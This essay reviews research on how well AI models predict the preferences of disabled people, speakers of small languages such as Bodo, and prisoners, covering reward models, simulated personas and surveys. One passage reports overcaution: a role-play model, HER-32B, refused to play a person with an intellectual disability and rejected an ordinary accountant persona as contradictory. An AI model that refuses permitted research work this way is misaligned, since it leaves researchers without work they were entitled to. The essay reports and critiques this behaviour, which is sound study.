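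Even so, the language models did much better than three widely used moderation tools, whose toxicity ratings for the ableist comments averaged between 3.3 and 4.0. A website that replaced one of these tools with a language model would probably catch more of the abuse that disabled people face.

Another 40 disabled people reviewed the models' explanations of why comments were ableist. They appreciated that the models recognized common forms of prejudice and explained them briefly, but many found the explanations vague, clinical or judgmental. When a commenter claimed that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines, Claude replied that this misunderstood disability in general. A disabled participant explained more specifically that many legally blind people have some sight. When a commenter prayed for God to take away someone's wheelchair, Gemini called the remark "extremely malicious".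 A disabled participant thought that people who say such things may just not realize why someone needs a wheelchair.

Focus groups by Gadiraju and colleagues in 2023 similarly found that models' responses were sometimes helpful but often contained misunderstandings, stereotypes and subtle biases, according to Dash and colleagues' summary.

In a later experiment, disabled people preferred a model's explanations of ableist language to those of other disabled people more often than the reverse. For *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked 110 disabled people to mark ableist language in short stories, explain the problem and suggest a correction. They combined the responses into one set of notes for each story and had GPT-4o write another. They then showed both sets to just over 100 other disabled people, saying that both came from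 AI. In total, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's notes, 23.4% preferred the notes based on disabled people's responses and 32.7% had no preference.

When participants judged the two sets of notes sentence by sentence, they agreed with both about equally often, so GPT-4o's advantage was probably more about presentation than substance. Its notes were tidy and easy to skim, and its corrections tended to soften a few words and leave the plot unchanged. The notes based on disabled people's responses were more forceful and made bolder changes. In a story about an autistic software developer, for example, admiring colleagues gather to learn from her approach, and these notes changed the scene so that she offers to teach them.

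The researchers also put the first group at a disadvantage against GPT-4o by asking them to write like a spell checker and leave out personal anecdotes, even though participants in the earlier study had wanted more warmth and personal experience. Disabled people writing freely might have done better, or they might have written something less tidy that readers liked even less.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Phutane and colleagues asked what was wrong with models' explanations, and people can find many faults in an explanation they would still choose over the alternative. Their participants also knew they were criticizing AI, whereas Smith and colleagues attributed both sets of notes to AI so that beliefs about who wrote them wouldn't affect the comparison. This makes Smith and colleagues' experiment the better test of which explanations people prefer. It also suggests a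 benefit for disabled people, who might no longer have to keep correcting everyone else's language.

Reading the notes also changed some people's minds. One participant had seen nothing ableist in a story until the AI notes pointed it out. The notes may have helped this person notice something they already cared about, or persuaded them to adopt the model's standard. A correct prediction of someone's view before they read an explanation would therefore be stronger evidence that the model can identify what they think than their agreement afterward.

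Both studies were about language rather than daily life. A model could explain ableism well and still book a hotel room that doesn't suit a blind traveller. Researchers could test for this by asking disabled people to choose between complete travel plans, job suggestions or care arrangements, and comparing their choices with a model's predictions.

### Different wishes under one label

Disabled people often disagree about what is ableist, even when they have the same kind of disability. In the first part of Smith and colleagues' study, agreement corrected for chance (kappa) ranged from 0.18 among people with reduced mobility to 0.40 among people with intellectual or learning disabilities. A third of participants objected to a sentence in which a blind character feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of fresh coffee fills the room. Some people prefer "person with autism" and others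 "autistic person", so neither term will please everybody.

People who share a broad disability label can need very different things. A Deaf person whose first language is a sign language may want an interpreter at a hospital appointment, because captions would be in a second language. Someone who lost their hearing at 70 and never learned to sign would probably want the captions. Both come under "hearing" in the studies by Panda and Dash. In Dash and colleagues' test, an answer that mentioned only captions would count as covering the category, even though it would not meet the signer's need.

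People with intellectual disabilities may want shorter sentences and fewer choices at once, but some would resent a model that decided this for them. A person who uses a communication aid may have complex things to say and need only more time to say them. A chatbot that simplifies its language in response to short, slow messages is wrongly treating how someone communicates as a measure of how well they understand. Someone else may be glad to have a model finish their sentences, as long as it doesn't change what they meant.

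The studies in which disabled people judge models' answers largely leave out the people whose wishes are hardest to find in training data, such as those whose first language is a sign language and those with intellectual disabilities. All the disabled people in Phutane and colleagues' study reported native fluency in English, which excludes many people whose first language is a sign language. Smith and colleagues recruited only people with at least a bachelor's degree and some training or coursework on diversity or disability, so their category "intellectual or learning disability" must have consisted mostly of people with conditions such as dyslexia. Aljedaani and Mollik found a similar gap in research on web accessibility, which contains little work on guidelines for people with cognitive disabilities.

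### Do models exaggerate the cost of poor health?

Models may overestimate the harm of poor health, much as outsiders often underestimate the quality of life with a disability. In the life-satisfaction study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, survey respondents in poor health reported lower satisfaction, but the models predicted a larger difference than there was.

This is only weak evidence about disability. The survey asked people to rate their own health, and someone with a serious disability may rate theirs as good, as the stroke survivor in her late eighties did. The models also overstated the harm of unemployment, so they may exaggerate any conspicuous misfortune. Life satisfaction is also different from preference. To find out whether models overrate health when they predict people's choices, researchers would need to measure precisely how much people would give up for better health.

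Models that give too little weight to how free people feel might make the same mistake when giving advice. They might focus too much on treatment and too little on whether a disabled person can decide when to get up or who helps her wash. The study didn't test advice, but researchers could check for this by asking disabled people to choose between care plans that differ in treatment and in control over daily routines.

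### A simulated person can be consistent and wrong

Developers sometimes test a simulated person by checking whether it stays in character. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The researchers told the models to act as students with few, some or many traits of ADHD, a condition that affects attention and impulse control. Each simulated student described a school day, then filled in an ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36.

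The students with many traits scored consistently, averaging 30.2 with a standard deviation of 1.8 across models, instructions and repeated runs. Their questionnaire scores also stayed almost the same during longer conversations, but the traits became less visible in what they said. Other models, which were not given the instructions, rated the last three exchanges 4 points lower on average than the first three. When the researchers replaced free conversation with fixed questions about school situations, the decline shrank to 0.1 points.

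Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that the simulated students resembled real students with ADHD. Five psychologists agreed closely with the models' ratings of 20 of the texts, but this shows only that the texts displayed the traits the questionnaire describes. A simulated student could consistently ask for a silent room, for example, and still misrepresent students who concentrate better with music.

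One of the study's own results gives reason for doubt. Some models received only the instruction "You are a student". They scored 18.2 on the questionnaire, almost the same as the 18.0 of students with some ADHD traits. But the models that rated their stories gave them only 4.4. A score of 18 is exactly the middle of the scale, so the models may have picked middling answers because they had no other information. A researcher who looked only at the questionnaire would conclude that an ordinary simulated student had moderate ADHD.

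Some designers avoid the problem by analysing the task instead of simulating a person. *NeuroDivSim* (Beckefeld and Detjen, 2026) uses a language model to break a task such as booking a hotel into steps, which a designer then checks. A fixed set of rules estimates where the task would strain someone's attention or reading. In one example, the estimated booking time is 399 seconds with settings based on ADHD research and 373 with generic settings. Beckefeld and Detjen stress that these figures follow from the tool's assumptions and don't predict how anyone with ADHD would behave. They also note that needs vary among people with the same diagnosis, so a designer who finds a possible problem still has to ask users whether it bothers them.

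Researchers can test a simulation properly when people can compare it with their own experience. In *VIP-Sim*, Rädler, Colley and Rukzio (2025) worked with seven people with vision impairments on software that shows sighted designers how a screen might look to someone with such an impairment. The software uses visual effects, not a language model. The participants compared the effects with what they saw, and the researchers adjusted the software when the two didn't match. Five of the seven felt it reproduced their own impairment well, but participants still doubted whether it would represent other people's.

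## Can preferences learned in large languages be carried over to rare ones?

A model may give a speaker of Bodo, a language of north-east India, a worse answer than it gives an English speaker who wants the same thing, because it reads Bodo poorly. A model that reads Bodo well can still be wrong about what Bodo speakers want. Researchers often treat these as one problem, although they need different solutions.

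Suppose a woman asks in Bodo for help with a letter to her parents, who want her to turn down a job in Delhi. A model with poor Bodo may not be able to tell a warm draft from a rude one. Even a model fluent in Bodo may write the letter an American would like, one that firmly states her independence, when she would rather ask an uncle to speak for her.

Translated test data can reveal a model's poor grasp of Bodo, but not whether it has learned what Bodo speakers prefer. Researchers translate pairs of answers that English speakers have compared and keep the English speakers' choices as the correct ones. If they would agree with 85 of 100 of those choices, a model that knew Bodo speakers' preferences perfectly would score 85%, while one that copied the English speakers' preferences would score 100%.

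### A reward model that fails in Bodo

*RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward model that scores how safe answers are. The model was given the question "Can you teach me to hotwire cars?" with a safe answer and an unsafe one. In English and Hindi, it scored the safe answer higher. In Bodo, it gave the unsafe answer −2.45 and the safe one −3.64. The scores have no fixed unit, but higher means safer, so the model ranked the two answers in the wrong order. Training a chatbot on these scores would reward it for giving the unsafe answer in Bodo, but not in English or Hindi.

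To see how common such errors were, the researchers machine-translated three English preference datasets into Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, and reviewed the translations by hand. The table shows how often the reward model scored the preferred answer higher on 700 pairs about safety, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Language | No examples | Random examples | Examples chosen for relevance | Relic |
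|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3% | 55.4% | 58.7% | 64.3% |
| Santali | 43.8% | 45.9% | 46.7% | 67.9% |
| Manipuri | 47.9% | 45.4% | 54.2% | 62.8% |
| Odia | 62.5% | 56.5% | 71.7% | 77.7% |

Without examples, the model did about as well as random guessing in Bodo and Manipuri. In Santali it did worse than random guessing, by a larger margin than chance would easily explain.

The researchers' method, Relic, leaves the reward model unchanged and puts up to eight labelled examples before the answer being scored. The examples come from larger Indian languages, such as Hindi or Bengali, which the model handles better. Choosing them is the hard part, because random examples hardly helped and sometimes made the results worse.

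Relic therefore trains a separate selector. To train it, Relic takes a Bodo answer already labelled good or bad and finds the 25 good and 25 bad Hindi answers that most resemble it. These form 625 pairs of one good and one bad answer, and Relic tries each pair in front of the Bodo answer. The most useful pair is the one that gives a good Bodo answer its highest score, or a bad one its lowest. The selector learns to pick such pairs and can then pick them for unlabelled answers.

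Contrasting pairs and examples from larger languages both improved accuracy. Averaged over the four languages, accuracy was 57.8% with neither, about 64% with only one and 68.1% with both. Across all three datasets and two reward models, Relic raised accuracy by 5 to 24 percentage points, with an average of about 12.

That is a large improvement, but the reward models still got 22% to 42% of pairs wrong. The selector also needs 1,000 labelled answers in the target language, which is a lot to ask of a small community. Because the verdicts came from the English datasets, even a perfect score would not show that the model's choices matched what Bodo speakers prefer.

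A reward model can also rank answers correctly within each language and still score the same answer differently across languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compares how AI evaluators, including four reward models, score the same answers in 23 languages, and reports a bias in favour of languages with less data. If a developer blocks every answer that scores below a fixed threshold, such a bias could let through a bad answer in a language with little data that would be blocked in English.

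### Training on many languages to need less of one

Relic works with a finished reward model. Meta-learning instead changes the training, so that a model can pick up a new language's preferences from very few comparisons. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, do this as follows:

1. Choose a language with plenty of comparisons, such as Spanish, and make a trial copy of the model.
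2. Adjust the copy slightly, using a small batch of Spanish comparisons.
3. Test the adjusted copy on different Spanish comparisons.
4. Repeat this with other languages, then change the original model in the direction that would have made the adjusted copies do better.
5. After a few hundred rounds, train the resulting model in the ordinary way on 100 comparisons in the new language.

In mathematical terms, the method looks for the settings $\omega$ that minimize

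$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[L\big(\omega-\alpha\nabla L(\omega;\tau);\,\tau\big)\right]$$

where $L(\omega;\tau)$ is the model's error on language $\tau$ and $\alpha$ is the size of the trial adjustment. If $\alpha$ is zero, this becomes ordinary multilingual training, which looks for settings that already work well across the training languages. Meta-learning looks for settings that work well after a small adjustment.

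Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, on four Romance languages and then on 100 comparisons in a target language. A reward model compared its answers to 1,000 prompts with the original model's. The table shows how often the trained model won, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Target language | Meta-learning | Ordinary multilingual training | 100 target comparisons only |
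|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 75.4% | 61.1% | 53.7% |
| Slovak | 79.7% | 70.0% | 64.0% |
| Indonesian | 76.9% | 63.6% | 49.0% |
| Malayalam | 65.0% | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| Kannada | 78.4% | 57.4% | 59.3% |

In a variant with a separate reward model, the win rate in Indonesian was 82.1%, compared with 48.7% for training on the 100 comparisons alone. This 33.4-point gap is the study's largest gain over training on the target language alone. In French and Catalan, which are closely related to the training languages, meta-learning beat ordinary multilingual training by less than one point.

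Meta-learning helped a larger model less. With BLOOM, which has 7.1 billion parameters, it beat target-only training in French by 8 points, compared with 13 for the small model. When BLOOM had 40,000 comparisons in the target language, ordinary multilingual training did better than meta-learning. The method is therefore most useful when comparisons are very scarce, as they are for most small languages.

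It is less clear what the models learned from the 100 comparisons. In one example, the prompt is a request in Romanian for three marketing strategies. The original Gemma model replies in English with vague questions, while the meta-trained model replies mostly in Romanian, with relevant suggestions but poor grammar. Some of the meta-trained model's wins may therefore come from answering in the right language, which almost anyone would prefer.

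The main dataset also makes transfer easier because it derives from Alpaca, a collection of English instructions. The requests in different languages therefore have a common origin and reflect little of what local speakers might want. This may help explain why it didn't matter which languages the model learned from first. French results were about equally good after training on Romance languages, on a group that included Vietnamese and Arabic, and on one that included Chinese and Kannada. Reward models trained on the same data scored the results, so no speaker of Malayalam or Kannada judged whether the answers improved. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may carry over the norms of larger languages and doesn't guarantee answers that suit a particular community.

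The target languages all have many speakers. Bodo has more than a million, Slovak about five million, Malayalam and Kannada tens of millions each, and Indonesian over 200 million. Researchers call a language "low-resource" when it has little data, and *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for Pashto, which has 45 to 55 million speakers. A method that works for these languages could fail for one with 5,000 speakers and no standard spelling, because it may be hard to find enough text for the model to learn to read it.

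### Do reward models know one culture from another?

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge of local norms more directly. Its benchmark, CARB, covers everyday customs, values, safety and idioms in ten cultures, each in its main language. The reward model has to pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

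The best model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%, scoring 83.4% in German but only 69.9% in Arabic. Zhang and colleagues report that reward models generally did better in languages with more data, but this doesn't hold for the best one, which scored 79.8% in Thai and 71.5% in English. Each culture has its own questions, so some gaps may reflect how hard the questions were. All ten languages are large, and models might well score lower on a benchmark for Bodo.

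Values were the hardest subject in CARB, and models' scores on them varied most between cultures. The researchers took these questions from the World Values Survey. A language model wrote the correct answer using a reference text about the right culture, and models given deliberately mismatched references wrote the three wrong ones. Human annotators checked a sample, but the researchers didn't ask local people to choose between the four answers. CARB can therefore show whether a reward model recognizes an accurate account of a culture, but not which answer local people would prefer, since a person may know the local custom and not want to follow it.

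To see what the reward models were responding to, the researchers also edited answers about Arab, Chinese and Spanish customs. They either changed the custom described or made superficial changes, such as rephrasing the answer or removing the culture's name. The best reward models reacted mainly to the changed custom, while the weaker ones reacted more to the superficial changes, so they might favour an answer that names the right country over one that gets the custom right.

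CARB also helps show how poorly a translated test measures cultural competence. Zhang and colleagues trained a chatbot with each of 17 reward models and tested the chatbots on cultural tasks. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while their scores on M-RewardBench, a translated general-purpose test, explained less than 10%. Part of this difference must come from subject matter, since M-RewardBench isn't about culture in any language. But a developer who picked a reward model by its score on the translated test would learn almost nothing about how well it handles local norms.

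Training can improve this kind of knowledge. When the researchers taught a small Qwen model to write criteria suited to the culture before judging, its accuracy rose from 62.6% to 78.8% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions, but by only about three points on M-RewardBench.

### Preferences collected in the speakers' own language

Some datasets described as multilingual preferences are much narrower than that description suggests. *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) paired machine translations from English into eight languages with versions that human editors had corrected, and treated the corrected versions as preferred. In one German example, the two versions differ only in that the machine left the English word "turncoat" untranslated. A model trained on such pairs may learn to write better German without learning what Germans want from a chatbot.

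Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) argue in *IndoPref* that datasets translated from English often lack cultural and linguistic authenticity. They collected preferences directly in Indonesian, from annotators who judged text that language models had generated. Their argument is plausible, but showing how much the difference matters would take a direct comparison, such as training two copies of a model, one on native and one on translated preferences, and having Indonesians judge both.

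The strongest evidence from speakers concerns Basque, a far smaller language. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) invited Basque speakers to write their own prompts and compare answers from different models. In 14 days, about 1,680 people made 12,890 comparisons. They judged content and quality of Basque separately, because some models gave sensible answers in poor Basque. Translated tests can't separate the two because they come with only a single judgment from English speakers.

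The researchers then compared ways of building a Basque assistant. Models trained on ordinary Basque text did much better with these judges than models that weren't. Starting from a model that had already been trained as an assistant in English also worked better than starting from a raw text predictor. The largest model built this way was competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models at the time, even though it had seen no Basque examples of how an assistant should respond.

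This is good evidence that much of what makes an answer helpful carries over from English to Basque, because Basque speakers judged the answers. But most of them had a university degree, and they live in a wealthy European region where people also speak Spanish. Their preferences may be unusually close to those already represented in models' training data.

People from the same country can also disagree with each other. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, trained a model on value questions from China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. Five Indonesians had answered each Indonesian question, and on 72 of the 366 questions two answers tied for first place. The model answered 65.1% of new questions correctly when trained only on the majority's answer, and 68.9% when trained on all five votes. A developer who replaces American preferences with a single "Indonesian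 preference" would still be ignoring the differences among Indonesians.

The study also contains some evidence of transfer between countries. Accuracy on the Sri Lankan questions was 83.4% when the model trained on them alone and 87.3% when it trained on questions from all three countries together. The model may have learned something about values from the Chinese and Indonesian data, or just more about how to answer this type of question.

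### How much do people want the same things?

The strongest argument for transfer is that most preferences are widely shared. People everywhere want true, clear and relevant answers, and hardly anyone wants to be insulted. If so, a model that has learned these preferences in English only needs to understand Bodo well enough to apply them. Ghosal and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which reward models trained on English comparisons transferred to other languages, although mostly to languages with plenty of data.

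*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) provides some support, though again only from large languages. Its models identified the answer people preferred with 65% to 69% accuracy in all seven languages tested, including German and Japanese. When the researchers grouped people's choices by location and age, a simple classifier could still separate preferred from rejected answers in the models' internal activity about as well as in standard datasets. But similar accuracy only shows that each group's choices were about equally easy to detect, and the groups may have preferred different answers.

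A survey from Sri Lanka gives a more direct indication. In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) asked 205 people in Sinhala, Tamil and English about 51 possible values, and a majority endorsed 40 of them. Many of these, such as health, generosity and determination, would be popular almost anywhere. The researchers then wrote 1,000 test questions in English and Sinhala that ask a model which of two statements is justifiable, or whether both or neither are.

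The best model, Gemma 4 31B, answered correctly 95.1% of the time in English and 95.5% in Sinhala, which has about 16 million native speakers. So for at least one "low-resource" language, the gap with English has almost disappeared in some recent models. Other models still did much worse in Sinhala. Qwen3-8B fell from 88.4% in English to 60.7% in Sinhala, and Command-R, a 2024 model, fell from 71.1% to 28.6%, close to random guessing. These models answered the same questions well in English, so their errors in Sinhala came mostly from weak Sinhala rather than from not knowing what Sri Lankans value.

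Gemma's 95% score on the test doesn't show that it can identify what Sri Lankans want 95% of the time. Telling models to answer from a Sri Lankan point of view made little difference compared with asking about universal values. This may be because values are shared, or because the test contains few questions on which Sri Lankans differ from other people. The survey also favoured agreement, because it kept only values that most respondents endorsed. Its respondents were online volunteers, some ethnic and religious groups were barely represented, and the test has no Tamil version.

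Transfer is likely to fail where a community's preferences differ from those of people who speak larger languages. Even if 95% of preferences are shared, a model that ignores the rest will make all its errors on the same subjects, perhaps family obligations, religion or how to address an elder. More comparisons from larger languages wouldn't correct these errors.

Some wishes are also nearly impossible to infer from English speakers' comparisons, because they concern the rare language itself. A Basque speaker may want an answer in their own dialect or in the standard language. Someone whose language has more than one spelling system may care a great deal which one a model uses, and a speaker of an endangered language may want a model to revive an old word where others would borrow one from Hindi or Spanish. Some speakers would prefer that a model not learn their language at all without the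 community's consent.

If a community has time for only 100 comparisons of answers, it should probably use them on subjects where speakers expect outsiders to misunderstand them. A developer would learn more from these than from comparisons of polite and rude answers. A model can learn from English that polite answers are better, provided it has enough text in the community's language to learn to read it.

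## What can be learned about people whom surveys also miss, such as prisoners?

Prisoners publish little on the web, and the big surveys that researchers use to check models leave them out, so a model can be wrong about them without anyone noticing. Bodo speakers also write little online, but a researcher who doubts a model's predictions about them can ask them, which is much harder to do with prisoners.

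The General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked American attitudes since 1972, is a typical case. Marsden and Smith (2016), in *Overview*, explain that it covers only adults who live in households, which excludes people in prisons, nursing homes, military barracks and dormitories. It also excludes anyone who speaks neither English nor Spanish. About 97.4% of American adults lived in households in 2010, so leaving out the rest barely changes a national average, but it matters more for some groups. NORC, which runs the survey, reports in *GSS Codebook Appendix A* that 11.4% of people aged 75 and over lived outside households in 1980, mostly in nursing homes and long-term care, compared with about 1% of people aged 25 to 64.

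Researchers now use the GSS to check simulated respondents. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 survey on 52 attitude questions. Such a comparison can expose many errors, but errors about prisoners wouldn't change a model's score, because the survey samples households. The 2024 survey recruited extra minority respondents, but this doesn't help because they came from another panel of households, according to NORC's *GSS 2024 What's New*.

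### Has anyone tested a model on prisoners?

Research on simulated respondents doesn't seem to include any published study that compares a model's predictions with the answers of real prisoners or former prisoners, though one may exist in criminology or medicine.

Some researchers have simulated prisoners for other purposes. In *I Want to Break Free!* (2024), one model plays a prisoner and another plays a guard, whom the researchers set up to be abusive, respectful or neither. The study examines how models persuade and mistreat each other in a hierarchy, so it gives no evidence about what prisoners want.

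*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) argues that models are unlikely to be accurate about vulnerable or hard-to-reach people, because no single way of setting up a simulation was reliable even for typical respondents. This is a reasonable guess rather than a measured result. Models can do better for a marginalised group than for the majority, as when they predicted Black Americans' poll answers more accurately than white Americans'.

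### Simulated people with criminal records

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described 1,144 invented personas using 26 traits, including criminal records. Eight models, acting as these personas, filled in a personality questionnaire, judged moral dilemmas and introduced themselves. The researchers found that personas that should differ gave similar answers, which they call persona collapse.

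To measure how much of the range of real people's answers the simulated people covered, the researchers took questionnaire answers from 2,058 Americans. Around each person they drew a boundary just wide enough to include the few others with the most similar answers, then counted how many boundaries contained at least one simulated person. The share ranged from 6% to 80%, depending on the model, and rose little as the number of simulated people increased from 50 to 1,100. Simulating more prisoners therefore can't, alone, make a simulated set more varied.

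The study gives no separate result for criminal records, but its other results suggest two opposite mistakes. One is that a model might exaggerate the effect of a record. When personas had high or low levels of a trait such as extraversion, the models that followed these instructions best put the two groups more than six standard deviations apart. Xiao and colleagues compare this with typical differences between groups of people, which are below 0.5, but those groups weren't sorted by the trait itself. The top and bottom thirds of real people sorted by extraversion would differ by about four standard deviations, so the models exaggerated even by this fairer standard.

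A model might also ignore a persona's criminal record. A persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in its moral judgments, and the self-introductions mentioned social class only 23% of the time, compared with 89% for gender. Running the same personas with and without the record would show which mistake models make.

One printed self-introduction mentions an arrest. In it, Qwen3-30B-A3B plays a 63-year-old electrician in Chennai who calls himself "a man who made a wrong turn and found his way back". Many former prisoners would say something similar. Others maintain that they were innocent or are still angry about their sentence, and a model that always told a story of redemption would leave them out. One example is not enough to judge how often models tell that story.

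Models sometimes refuse to play a persona. HER-32B, a model built for role-play, declined to speak as someone with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotyping vulnerable groups. It also rejected an uneducated, neurotic and disagreeable accountant as contradictory. The lack of education is a fair objection, but many accountants are neurotic. The study reports no refusals over criminal records. But if a researcher drops the personas that a model refuses, the simulated population can miss some of the same people that household surveys miss. Most of the models tested were small and open, and none was a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so stronger models may behave differently.

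### What prisoners have told researchers

The largest source of prisoners' opinions is The Marshall Project, a news organisation that covers criminal justice. More than 54,000 people in 785 American prisons and jails answered questions on tablets for its *‘Trump Remains Very Popular Here’* (2024). An earlier survey had already contradicted the common belief that prisoners overwhelmingly support Democrats. In the 2024 results, which the Columbia University research centre Incite published as *Survey of the Incarcerated* (2024), 50% would have voted for Donald Trump and 18% for Joe Biden.

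The table compares some of these answers with polls of the public. The 2020 figures come from The Marshall Project's *How Do Your Political Views Compare To Those Of People Behind Bars?* (2020), which had about 2,400 imprisoned respondents.

| Opinion | Year | In prison or jail | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country is ready for a woman president (Democrats) | 2024 | 79% | 79% |
| The country is ready for a woman president (Republicans) | 2024 | 34% | 35% |
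| Approve of Biden as president (Democrats) | 2024 | 38% | 61% |
| George Floyd's death reflects a wider problem in policing (Democrats) | 2020 | 74% | 86% |
| George Floyd's death reflects a wider problem in policing (Republicans) | 2020 | 35% | 47% |
| Officials are handling the pandemic badly | 2020 | 56% | 56% |
| Non-violent offenders would do best after early release | 2020 | 30% | 70% |

A model that predicted imprisoned Democrats' views from those of other Democrats would be accurate on views about a woman president but off by 23 points on views about Biden. Prisoners in both parties were also less likely than the public to see George Floyd's killing by a police officer as part of a wider problem, the opposite of what an outsider might expect.

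These comparisons are rough because the prisoners volunteered, and the 2024 respondents were whiter than the prison population. The US government has a much better sample. For its 2016 Survey of Prison Inmates, interviewers spoke to 24,848 randomly selected people in 364 prisons, according to Glaze's *Methodology* (2019). But the survey covered mostly circumstances, such as offences, health and drug use. One question, about why prisoners took jobs that weren't required, came closer to measuring preferences, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics reports the answers in *Work Assignments Reported by Prisoners, 2016*. People in local jails are even less well covered, since the government last surveyed them nationally in 2002, according to the bureau's *Survey of Inmates in Local Jails Redesign and Pretest* (2025).

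Researchers can read prisoners' own words in the American Prison Writing Archive, which has put about 4,000 essays online. It has received work from 1,800 authors, or roughly one for every 800 people in American prisons at the time of the 2016 survey. Essays can reveal wishes that no survey covered, but not how common those wishes are.

Small studies can also reach people whom surveys miss. In *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole*, Savage, Nava and colleagues (2026) asked 31 former prisoners what technology they would want for parole, the supervised release that a board can grant before a sentence ends. Participants wanted help explaining the board's psychological concepts in familiar terms, documenting what they had achieved in prison and easing the work that parole creates for their families. They didn't ask for tools to dismantle the prison system.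 The paper appeared in July 2026, so a researcher could ask a model with an earlier training cutoff to guess what participants wanted, then compare its guesses with their answers.

### A test that researchers could run now

The existing surveys are good enough for a first test of whether models do worse on prisoners than on everyone else:

1. Choose questions that prisoners and the public have answered in the same wording. Two of The Marshall Project's 2020 questions qualify, because students at Cornell University also put them to a representative sample of more than 1,150 adults.
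2. Leave out results that the model may have read online. With access to the raw data, researchers could use unpublished breakdowns, such as the answers of women over 50.
3. Have the model predict the percentage who gave each answer, once for prisoners and once for the public, from equally detailed descriptions.
4. Subtract the model's error for the public from its error for prisoners, and average the result over all the questions.
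5. Check whether the model predicts prisoners better than a rule that gives them the public's answers.

In symbols, step 4 is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\Big[\text{TVD}\big(P_q^{\text{prison}},Q_q^{\text{prison}}\big)-\text{TVD}\big(P_q^{\text{public}},Q_q^{\text{public}}\big)\Big]$$

where $P_q$ is the real distribution of answers to question $q$, $Q_q$ is the model's prediction and TVD, as in SimBench, is the share of misplaced answers. A positive $\Delta$ means larger errors for prisoners.

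Suppose a model predicts that 65% of the public and 65% of prisoners think non-violent offenders would do best after early release. It is off by 5 points for the public and 35 for prisoners, a difference of 30. If it also predicts that 50% of each group think officials are handling the pandemic badly, it is off by 6 points for both, and the difference is zero. Because this difference depends heavily on which questions are chosen, a serious test would need dozens of them.

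The unrepresentative sample is a bigger problem. A model that was right about prisoners in general could look wrong when checked against the ones who volunteered. Making predictions for narrower groups would help, since 67% of white men in the 2020 survey supported Trump but only 36% of white women did. Researchers can also give more weight to underrepresented groups, and a sociologist at Columbia was working on such weights in 2024. However, the weights depend on accurate population counts. Kajstura (2026), writing for a campaign group in *Advocates warn Census Bureau of impending test failure*, says that the 2020 census put at least one prison or jail in every state in the wrong place, and that the Census Bureau has dropped prisons from its main 2026 trial.

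The most useful question for this test may be what would have made the most difference in prisoners' lives. In Incite's results, mental health counselling came first with 34%, followed by drug treatment with 14% and affordable housing with 12%. Respondents could choose several answers, but the published figures add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all answers chosen rather than of respondents. A researcher who read them as shares of respondents would mark a correct prediction as wrong.

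The same test could show whether text by prisoners improves the model's predictions. Researchers would repeat it after giving the model prisoners' essays from the archive, and again after giving it equally long articles about prison by outsiders. If the essays improved its predictions and the articles did not, that would be evidence that the model had lacked the prisoners' own point of view.

### Why it is hard to ask prisoners more

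Researchers need a prison's permission to enter, and the prison can keep them away from particular people. Prisons refused access to 2,376 of the people selected for the 2016 survey. Most of them were in one state, which barred interviewers from seeing anyone held apart from the general prison population. People in isolation may have quite different wishes from other prisoners, and a survey that excludes them would miss those wishes.

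Prisoners can't be sure that their answers will stay private. Staff can usually read their mail and listen to their calls, and the companies that supply their tablets work with the prisons. A prisoner who wants a different job because of the guard who supervises his current one may not say so. Some surveys reduce this risk. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *National Inmate Survey (NIS)*, which asks about sexual assault, prisoners answer in private on a touchscreen. It also reads the questions aloud, so people who read poorly can take part.

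Prisoners may also feel pressure to take part, because many earn less than a dollar an hour and even a small payment can be hard to turn down. Savage and colleagues paid nothing for this reason, although their participants had already left prison. In the United States, federal rules that cover much publicly funded research restrict which studies may involve prisoners. They also require a prisoner or a prisoners' representative on the ethics board, and an assurance that taking part won't affect parole. These protections also slow studies down and discourage some researchers from including prisoners.

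About a fifth of the eligible prisoners in the 2016 survey refused to take part, most of them after talking to an interviewer. But of those who took part, 99.3% also let the government link their answers to records such as their employment and criminal history for up to five years. They may have trusted the interviewers, or they may have agreed because the interviewers requested both permissions together and let people agree to less only if they objected.

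Fear can shape answers even when taking part is voluntary. Savage and colleagues' participants said parole officials had fixed ideas of how a rehabilitated person should speak and saw people who didn't fit them as manipulative. Someone who has spent years preparing for a parole hearing may give a researcher the answers a parole board would like, such as praise for a course they found useless. A model trained on those answers would learn what prisoners think is safe to say. Asking former prisoners can help, though those on parole can still be sent back to prison.

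### Care homes and people without internet access

Many of these obstacles also exist in care homes. Household surveys leave out residents, and staff or relatives may decide who can talk to a researcher. A woman who depends on a carer to wash and dress her may not want to criticize that carer. The special rules for research on prisoners don't normally apply to her, but if she has dementia, it can be hard to tell whether she understands what she is agreeing to.

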